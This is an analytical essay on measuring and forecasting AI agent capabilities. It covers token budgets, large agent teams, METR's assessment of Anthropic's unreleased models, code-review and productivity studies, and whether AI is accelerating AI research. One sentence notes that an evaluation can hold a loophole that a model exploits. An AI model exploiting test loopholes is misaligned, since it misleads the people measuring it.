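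A tester can check whether too small a token budget is holding down a model's score by running the same tasks at several budgets, each twice the last, and seeing whether success is still rising at the largest. This soon gets expensive. In its hacking tests, AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds five points, raising the rate from 40% to 60% takes 16 times the tokens, and reaching 80% takes 256 times. Long tasks are expensive even at a single budget. If a week-long task takes a billion tokens at an average price of $1 per million, one run costs $1,000, and running 30 such tasks six times each costs $180,000 for a single model.

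More compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI found the largest benefits where agents could check their own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and very little benefit where feedback was late or missing.

Even with good feedback, an agent may keep refining a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents assigned to train another model to do well on a test. When the test was school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the remaining 11 million or so tokens added only 2.1 points. When a harder test required a strategy the agent hadn't started with, more tokens improved its execution but didn't lead it to a better strategy. This fits METR's finding that an agent usually either passes all six runs of a task or fails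 all six.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Beyond a certain token budget, starting several agents works better than letting one continue. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

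The paper used independent attempts as its baseline. Suppose one group makes ten times as many attempts as another, and each group keeps its best result. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds are ten to one that the best attempt comes from the larger group. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds exactly 400 points. At small budgets, several agents gained more than this in a single session, because they could build on their earlier work. By the largest budgets, all of them were gaining less than this in the pooled results. They were still improving, but new attempts would have been a better use of the tokens.

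Agents in the largest teams of 2026 communicated with each other rather than only making separate attempts. In September, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens over about 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The computing would have cost about $10 million at current prices, according to HotNews.ro's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică*.

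That comes to about $1,000, 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, so a single agent would have needed a century to do as much, even if it never lost track of what it was doing.

The proof shows what the team could do, but much less about what each agent could do alone. If a lone agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, and the attempts were independent, 10,000 agents would have a 63% chance of finding it. Real attempts by copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, so this calculation overstates the chance that isolated agents would succeed. The messages may have helped by spreading the agents over different approaches or by passing on partial results. But we can't tell from the success alone how much of it came from communication, the number of attempts or the underlying model, which The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI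 solve a Millennium Prize problem?* describes as unreleased.

People also decided where to use the compute. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that others had solved major problems, and tried several of the open Millennium Prize problems. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a result about the related Euler equations. After they succeeded, OpenAI put 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. More than half of the roughly 300 billion tokens produced in the whole effort went to other problems. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started on the equations only after news of his work with Levent Alpöge had reached the company. OpenAI says it hadn't seen any of that work, HotNews.ro reports. But even a rumour can help, because it suggests which problems can now be solved.

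Dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to produce Anthropic's computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published the same month. Fifty agents running nonstop would have worked about 13,000 hours, a small fraction of the Navier–Stokes total. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents only had to turn a very long human argument into steps that a computer could check. That job suits a team well because the checker rejects any faulty piece and agents can divide the work into many smaller statements, more neatly than they could divide most jobs in an ordinary company.

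To measure what teamwork adds, a tester needs to compare the team with at least a single agent that works for longer and many agents that can't communicate, all at the same total budget. If the team beats both, its organisation has added something. For short tasks, this triples the cost of testing the team alone. For Navier–Stokes, testing the agents that can't communicate would cost about another $10 million, and one run of each kind would still be weak evidence. The cost matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a dangerous result is possible, since an attacker with enough money could also run a team.

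### Models that companies keep inside

Outsiders need access to the company to find out how good an unreleased model is, because testing public models more thoroughly can't reveal this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far. It took 11 weeks and covered three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October.

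Among public models in 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. To measure how Anthropic's models improved, including the internal ones, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two measures have different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how many hours ahead of the public models the internal ones are.

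The index does allow a comparison of trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that hard to defend because they continue the faster growth. Including them raised the estimated rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, a small increase compared with METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The internal models are therefore better evidence that the faster growth has lasted than that it is faster than the public models suggested.

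A company's lead over its own public models can still be large in hours. If the horizons of internal models double every 3.6 months, as those of public models do, a three-month lead is about 0.8 of a doubling. When the best public agent has a 40-hour horizon, the internal one would have a horizon of about 71 hours. This calculation assumes that the company's newest model is also its best agent, which may not be true.

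METR had access to non-public information, but Anthropic had the right to redact it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there had been redactions, but outsiders have to rely on its judgement for much of the argument. METR says that both its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret some of the evidence.

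### Improvements that nobody has tested

Herd's argument in 2023 was plausible, and each part he described existed in some form, but a forecaster who added a large gain for better scaffolds would have been wrong for more than a year. Looking easy is not evidence that an untested improvement would work. A crude attempt's failure is only weak evidence that a better one would fail, since Voyager did well within weeks of AutoGPT's disappointing start.

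Gains that people measured separately may overlap, so multiplying them can overstate their combined effect. If a better scaffold, a larger budget, a team and an internal model would each double the horizon, all four together could still increase it less than 16-fold. The scaffold may help mainly by making the agent check its work, and the larger budget may help by allowing the same checks. A team may also find solutions that a stronger model would find alone. Testing every combination of the four would take 16 experiments, and at $180,000 each they would cost nearly $3 million.

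A forecaster with less money can add the gains that have been measured in combination on similar tasks, and let untested gains raise the upper end of the range without moving the median. There is good reason to expect a larger budget to raise scores on AISI's hacking tasks. There is much less reason to expect it to help with a task that has slow feedback, such as planning a company's strategy, where 10,000 agents might do no better than ten.

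## Testing whether the gains carry over to real work

Better scaffolds, larger token budgets and teams of agents mostly raise scores on tasks that a program can check, but much paid work can't be checked that way. Lee points out that tasks at work are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. Sometimes the goal is unclear or changes halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good. Mistakes also have worse consequences than they do in METR's task suite.

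Even the login repair would be harder in a real company. The agent's code might reject empty passwords and pass every test, but clash with a change another team is making that week or duplicate a check in another file. An engineer who has worked there for years would know about both, but an agent can draw only on what the model learned in training and what it finds through the scaffold.

A tester has roughly four ways to find out how useful an agent is, and each misses something.

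| Method | What it would measure in the login case | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Whether the code passes the tests | Any fault that nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert review | Whether the person in charge of the code would accept it | Whether the agent saved anyone time; reviewers also disagree |
| Randomised trial | Whether developers finish such repairs sooner with an agent | Work that people refuse to do without AI |
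| Output data | Whether the company releases more software | What caused the change |

These methods can produce very different results for the same agent. An agent might write code that passes the tests but that a reviewer rejects, or save a developer an hour without helping the company release anything sooner.

### When maintainers review the code

SWE-bench Verified takes real bugs from open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) and scores each fix by running tests. METR (2026) tested whether the projects' maintainers, the people who decide which changes go in, would accept the fixes that pass. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They either accepted each fix or requested changes and gave a reason, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

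Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the five models passed the automatic tests on 56% of the 95 faults, but their adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower, at about 32%. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the tests had missed that the repair broke other code or didn't properly fix the fault. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 faults and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse, so models with nearly the same score can differ a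 good deal in usefulness.

The agents had only one attempt at each repair, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the quality problems, and it doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. But METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which projects normally expect contributors to write. The repairs were also small (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), and a larger change would give a reviewer more to object to.

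If acceptance were also improving more slowly than test scores, that would matter a great deal for forecasts. METR found that acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than test scores. The study is therefore good evidence of a gap but poor evidence that it is growing. It also includes no models from 2026.

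METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks that people treat as measures of usefulness at work, including GDPval-AA for office work and UpBench for freelance jobs.

### The 2025 trial and its sequel

Even a repair that a maintainer would accept may not save time if a developer needs an hour to explain the problem to the agent and check the result. A randomised trial can directly measure whether AI saves time. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

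Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) notes that the developers thought AI was speeding them up, which is a reason to be careful with surveys in which staff at AI companies estimate their own speed-up. The slowdown surprised METR too, partly because the best models of the time could already fix 40–52% of the SWE-bench Verified faults on their own. The maintainers later judged that much of the code that passed the tests would still have needed work, which makes the slowdown a little less surprising.

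The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns early-2025 tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. In the results, published in February 2026 (METR, 2026), the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

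Both intervals are consistent with no effect. Bowley complains that people were sharing the 18% figure as a new finding about productivity, even though METR had said the data were too compromised to give a reliable estimate. The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it, and 30–50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

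A few such tasks can account for most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight two-hour tasks that AI shortens by 5%, and two 20-hour tasks that AI cuts to two hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, a saving of about two-thirds. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the trial will show a saving of 5%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found some sign of this. The speed-up was 6% over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The tasks that developers held back were probably more like these, or were ones they expected AI to shorten even more.

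METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds, though it adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, so it was unclear how much time to count. Some never finished the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers also said they chose different tasks when they had an agent. If an agent saves nine hours on a job that nobody would otherwise have done, the job may be worth far less than nine hours of work.

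METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a material speed-up from more recent models. That seems likely, but its size is unknown, and developers' reluctance to give up AI is only limited evidence of a speed-up. The developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them, and people can dislike working without a tool that saves effort even if it doesn't save much time.

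METR is considering several other designs. Short, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back tasks best suited to AI, though the tasks would be less like their own work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. That would reduce developers' selective choice of tasks, but it would deter even more of the keenest AI users, and METR would need more developers to detect an effect of the same size.

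### From more code to more software

Output data avoid the problem of finding volunteers, because researchers can count what people produce. In February, METR put Claude Code's share of the commits (saved code changes) on GitHub at about 4%. That figure shows that people use the agent, but not how much more they get done with it.

Suppose a firm's developers submit twice as many code changes once they have agents, and the share the firm later reverses doesn't rise. That would be evidence against the simplest worry, that the extra code is junk. But a firm usually reverses a change only if it causes noticeable trouble. Clumsy code that works can stay for years and slow down everyone who has to edit it. A developer whose manager counts changes can also split one change into two, which doubles the count without any more work getting done.

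Even if all the extra code is good, the firm may not release much more software. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and fix what they complain about. If coding takes a share s of the total time and AI makes it k times as fast while everything else stays the same, the rate of releases is multiplied by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes a third of the time a firm needs to release software, and AI makes coding three times as fast with no loss of quality, the firm releases only about 29% more software. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by 50% unless the other steps also got faster.

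Researchers can also count downloads to see whether people want the extra software. Downloads are harder to interpret, because people have limited time to try new software, so twice as many good programs might not get twice as many downloads. But if the additional programs met important needs, at least some of them should find users.

### Work that no program can score

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement and matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America, which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

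An evaluation design is hard to check because it can meet every stated requirement and still be worthless. It might measure something nobody needs to know, or have a loophole that no one spots until a model exploits it. Finding out can take weeks, and by then the bad result may have several possible explanations. Reinforcement learning is therefore much harder to apply to designing evaluations than to repairing a login.

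Two months earlier, METR (2026) had used both kinds of task to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. One of the five tasks was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest scored by how quickly entrants can train a small language model. Another, probably the one the press described as the philosophical task, used a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings, because the quality of an argument has to be judged by human opinion.

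The complete lack of useful designs may not be decisive, because the same press account says that Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached a grade of "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Perhaps a design can barely clear the bar without being something METR would use. The judges are also experts in this kind of work and may be hard to please. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted, so it would help to know how often METR's staff would find a capable new colleague's design useful if they weren't told who wrote each design.

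The rate of improvement is also hard to measure. Nobody knows how large a step it is from "clearly below" to "borderline above", or whether the next step will take three months or three years. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, wasn't surprised that models did poorly on open-ended ones.

OpenAI has a much larger sample of real work, because its researchers give agents paid work every day. The agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those for launching runs and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives results for broader categories from the same report. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication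 tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks for building research infrastructure. They had trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looked finished sometimes needed substantial correction.

In these figures, the agents did far better at communication than at code that runs a model, even though such code is easier to test than a message to colleagues. That doesn't fit the idea that agents are good at whatever a program can check and bad at everything else. But the tasks may not have been equally long, and people may more readily accept a readable summary with a subtle mistake than a program that crashes.

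Naam uses the companies' data to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. The result is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

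Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to each project. Even if that accounts for a factor of ten, the most that Naam's source suggests, benchmarks still overstate the length of real tasks by a factor of three or four.

### A lag that closes, or judgement that improves slowly

These gaps may be temporary. Models may learn to pass tests first, and their code quality and common sense may then catch up as developers build better scaffolds and companies learn how to use agents. Alternatively, agents may improve quickly only where feedback is quick, in which case the gap between their test results and their judgement will keep growing.

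Both explanations fit a single measurement, but they predict different trends. If agents' time horizon on real work follows their horizon on benchmarks with a fixed delay, and both double every 3.6 months, the ratio between them stays the same. A 33-fold gap is then about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months. If people's familiarity with their projects explains a factor of ten, the remaining gap is equivalent to a delay of about six months. But if the horizon on real work doubles only every seven months, the gap triples each year, so a 33-fold gap becomes about 100-fold after one year.

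Naam's case that the gap is growing rapidly rests on OpenAI's 80% horizons. The company's 50% horizons grew much faster, and a few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which rate will last.

Success rates on real work can also understate progress, because people change what they ask for. In Cotra and Narayanan's debate, Cotra discussed a proposal to track the share of live GitHub issues solved by AI rather than people. She pointed out that once AI can solve one kind of issue, people will use it for all issues of that kind, and the remaining issues will be the ones it can't solve. Something similar may happen inside OpenAI. If researchers give agents harder four-hour tasks as the agents improve, the success rate on four-hour tasks will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. A company could check this by having each new agent attempt the same few hundred real tasks from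 last year, with the same reviewers judging the work without knowing which agent did it.

METR could extend the maintainers' study by giving agents the reviewers' comments and letting them revise their repairs, as a human contributor would. If the problem is a lag in how people use agents, a round or two of comments should close most of the gap, and later models should need fewer rounds. If the problem is the agents' judgement, they will correct whatever the reviewer lists and then make the same kind of mistake in the next repair.

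If the lag is short, METR's staff should find at least some of AI's evaluation designs useful during 2027. If the models are still borderline at this work at the end of the year, while their horizon on verifiable tasks has grown about tenfold, that would be strong evidence that judgement improves more slowly. Release figures are less informative because they also depend on how quickly companies review and test, so they could rise without any new model or stay flat despite better ones.

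The evidence so far gives some support to both views. METR found that most of the improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. This suggests models can get better at things their tests leave out. But Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to check. The low grades for evaluation design fit that pattern, though they are improving.

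A forecaster shouldn't reduce every benchmark result by the same amount. The delay before benchmark gains show up in real work may be short for tasks with quick and reliable checks, including some dangerous ones. An attacker, for example, soon finds out whether an intrusion has succeeded and doesn't need a maintainer to approve the code. For research planning or running a business, a delay of six to 18 months is a reasonable starting point, with a real chance that it will get longer.

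## Checking whether agents speed up the research that improves them

AI research matters more for forecasts than most other real work because agents that speed it up make their own successors arrive sooner. Agents write the code for an experiment, run it and sort the results, which helps researchers find improvements and finish the company's next model sooner. That model can do more of the research, so the one after it may arrive even earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls AI's growing ability to build the next generation "recursive self-improvement", according to KSL. The Indian Express uses the term only for AI that designs its successor without human help. At Anthropic, recursive self-improvement has begun by Amodei's definition but not by the Indian Express's.

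### What keeps the loop going

As with software releases, the work that agents don't speed up limits the overall gain. If agents instantly do half the work of producing a new model and the other half takes as long as before, the pace of progress doubles. Agents would have to do three quarters of the work instantly to reach four times the original pace, and seven eighths to reach eight times.

The last parts of this research may be the hardest to hand over to agents, because they include work that is difficult to check, such as deciding which idea to test in an expensive training run. METR's staff found none of the agents' designs for new evaluations useful, which suggests that people will have to do some of this work for a while.

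Ideas also get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Suppose a company needs six months for its next model, and each new model makes research 30% faster than the previous one did. What happens then depends on how much more research each further model requires:

| Extra research each new model needs | First model | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |
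| 30% | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 40% | 6 months | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

In the bottom row, the agents help more with every generation, but progress still slows. AI can therefore make research much faster than it would otherwise be, even if research doesn't get faster every year.

Compute is another limit, since an agent that thinks of ten experiments in an afternoon still needs chips to run them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that a company's overall pace of research doubles only when its researchers become about 3.5 times as productive. This is a personal view that some colleagues dispute. If the pace grows as a fixed power of researchers' productivity, that power is about 0.55, and making researchers ten times as productive raises the pace about 3.6-fold. Agents might loosen this limit by choosing better experiments or finding smaller ones that answer the same question.

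Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. Scarce compute weakens the second stage, because labour is only part of the effort, and diminishing returns weaken the third. Davidson mainly asks whether the loop would keep accelerating if the company got no additional compute.

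### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Before assessing Anthropic, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and because progress depends so heavily on adding compute. Its staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, staff numbers, code and spending on agents. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's staff didn't try the unreleased models and hadn't asked to.

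Most of the team estimated a speed-up of about 2x on well-specified tasks compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3x to 3x plausible. They saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments over the next 12 months. However, their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in it.

The main evidence that outsiders can examine is a 1.9-fold increase in the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's complaint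 that such indexes don't have equal steps therefore matters in practice, since the estimated speedup depends on how the steps are spaced.

The baseline may also have been unusually slow. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals after a poor period, or its earlier models might have been less closely tuned to the tests. Epoch AI found that scores for reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) rise two to three times as fast as scores for other models. METR's baseline begins before the first reasoning models came out, so it averages slow early months with faster later ones and could be below the pace that Anthropic had already reached by October 2025.

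Toby Ord has a different objection, which Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, calls the strongest she has seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually produce a one-off jump. Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year, with 5 of those points due to the larger run. The underlying pace is then 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace. Ord gets about the same ratio from the real data.

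Two replies are somewhat persuasive. First, the three unreleased models stayed on the steeper slope instead of returning to the old one, which makes a single jump at Mythos less likely, though three models are a small sample. Second, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the comparison with other companies using public data. Rodriguez reports that Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but came away convinced.

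The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, not on the index. That may well be true, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to check the number. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts this drawback in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but defends the redactions, partly because the details are commercially sensitive. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

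The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that it doubled its pace is weaker. Readers who trust METR's judgement of the redacted material should keep their estimate near 2x, while those who give that material no weight should probably choose one closer to 1.5x.

Both figures are for tasks whose answers a program or an expert can check. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less, as Naam's data from OpenAI suggest. But METR notes that the index has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores hardly accelerated while AI began solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

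Revenue comes from all kinds of work, including work that is hard to check, and its growth has accelerated too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies apart from Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This doesn't show that any one company's growth sped up. Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

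### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, but others remain. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. New data or a research breakthrough could also have helped.

The 80% share that METR attributes to AI is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagree on the figure. If the total speed-up is 2x and the causes multiply, an 80% share means AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else contributes a factor of about 1.15.

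One argument that AI caused a large share of the acceleration is that the other causes might have started it but would not have sustained it for a year. Staff also said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try many more ideas. If one idea in 20 succeeds, a team that tests 40 a month instead of ten will find two improvements a month instead of one every two months, provided it has enough compute and the extra ideas are as good as the first ten.

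Rodriguez also finds the timing persuasive, because the line steepens around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late-2025 acceleration. If so, its timing is poor evidence for AI's role, even though AI may be the main cause now.

According to METR, as quoted by KSL, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but Anthropic's researchers see "signs of life". A model that could make such contributions would take over human work that currently limits the pace of research, so it could speed up research more than another improvement in coding would.

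### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers when they estimate their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort, voting with emoji, and because one person's gain isn't the same as a faster company.

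Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding such a claim is when taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely in April. A 12-fold gain would mean that a researcher does a year's work in a month. Raising 12 to the power of 0.55, the exponent implied by Kwa's estimate, gives a speedup of about four times for Anthropic's overall research, which is above the top of METR's range.

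AI's estimated factor of 1.7 implies that researchers are about 2.7 times as productive, which is closer to the results of other surveys. Participants in a survey METR (2026) published in May said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The difference makes sense if people use some of the saved time for things that weren't worth doing before. Even these answers may be too high, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

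Code counts have a similar problem. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa tried several economic models of how code contributes to research, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But the models assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, engineers who contribute eight times as much code are getting only four times as much done.

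Anthropic also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To reach METR's estimate of 1.7 times, AI would also have to make the other 74% of the work about 1.3 times as fast, which seems modest for staff who use Claude all day. So the 26% figure is compatible with METR's estimate but doesn't confirm it, because supervision takes time and the tasks Claude leads may be less important than the rest.

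### What METR said about the earlier risk reports

METR had criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys before. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. In a review published in May, METR agreed with this conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. It said the staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

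METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. This evidence is reasonable support for a claim about a model that people had already used for months. It would be much less useful for a new model, or for one that stays inside the company.

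The review's most important criticism was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI might speed up research substantially while people still do much of it, and that could also be dangerous. In the simple model above, agents can double the pace by taking over only half the work.

By August, partial automation had become the main issue. Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, Brinsa reports. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. The measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

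METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is met when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress.

### Who changed their forecasts

Greenblatt had expected a much smaller speed-up this year and said he had been seriously wrong. Rodriguez reports that METR's assessment has led Greenblatt to think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is much more likely within one to two years. Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year.

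Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation also leads to superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. Rodriguez describes a pattern that shows how the dates can become so short. Anthropic has just made two years of progress in one. If it made the next two years' worth in six months, the next in three months, and kept halving the time, all these later rounds together would take less than a year, however many there were.

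Each round in that pattern requires the company to halve the time everything takes, including training runs, experiments and human decisions. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration within 12 months, but that is much weaker than finding that the pace can double several times. The extrapolation is more useful as a warning of how little time there might be than as a median forecast.

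Davidson updated strongly towards AI fully automating AI research soon, because AI is already contributing more than he had expected and is improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point until AI reaches superintelligence. Anthropic's compute kept growing while METR was measuring its progress, so the data don't directly show how much AI would speed up its own improvement without more chips.

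Another method uses Anthropic's estimates of how much research Claude leads. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd projects from them that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The date depends heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points (slow, then fast, then slow again) reaches 90% around February. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the remaining work is of a different kind.

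Some people hardly changed their forecasts. thezvi made only minor revisions because he had already expected roughly this result, based on what companies and their staff were saying. The size of someone's update therefore mostly reflects what they believed in October, so a small one doesn't imply that they expect slow progress. Ord's 1.4x and Naam's shorter task lengths, by contrast, are reasons to think the evidence is weaker than METR's headline figure suggests.

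The revisions are also not fully independent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris are colleagues, Greenblatt helped Cotra with her modelling, and all of them were reacting to the same assessment of one company. If METR has misjudged the redacted evidence, they are probably all wrong in the same direction.

The next six months should help show whether the acceleration compounds. If the speedup stayed at 2x, Anthropic would make about a year's worth of progress at its old rate by May 2027, and under the compounding pattern it would make two years' worth. Even that difference might be only just visible in the benchmark scores, because the top of METR's 95% interval for the past year is nearly twice the bottom.

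## Deciding whether a surprise is good or bad news for safety

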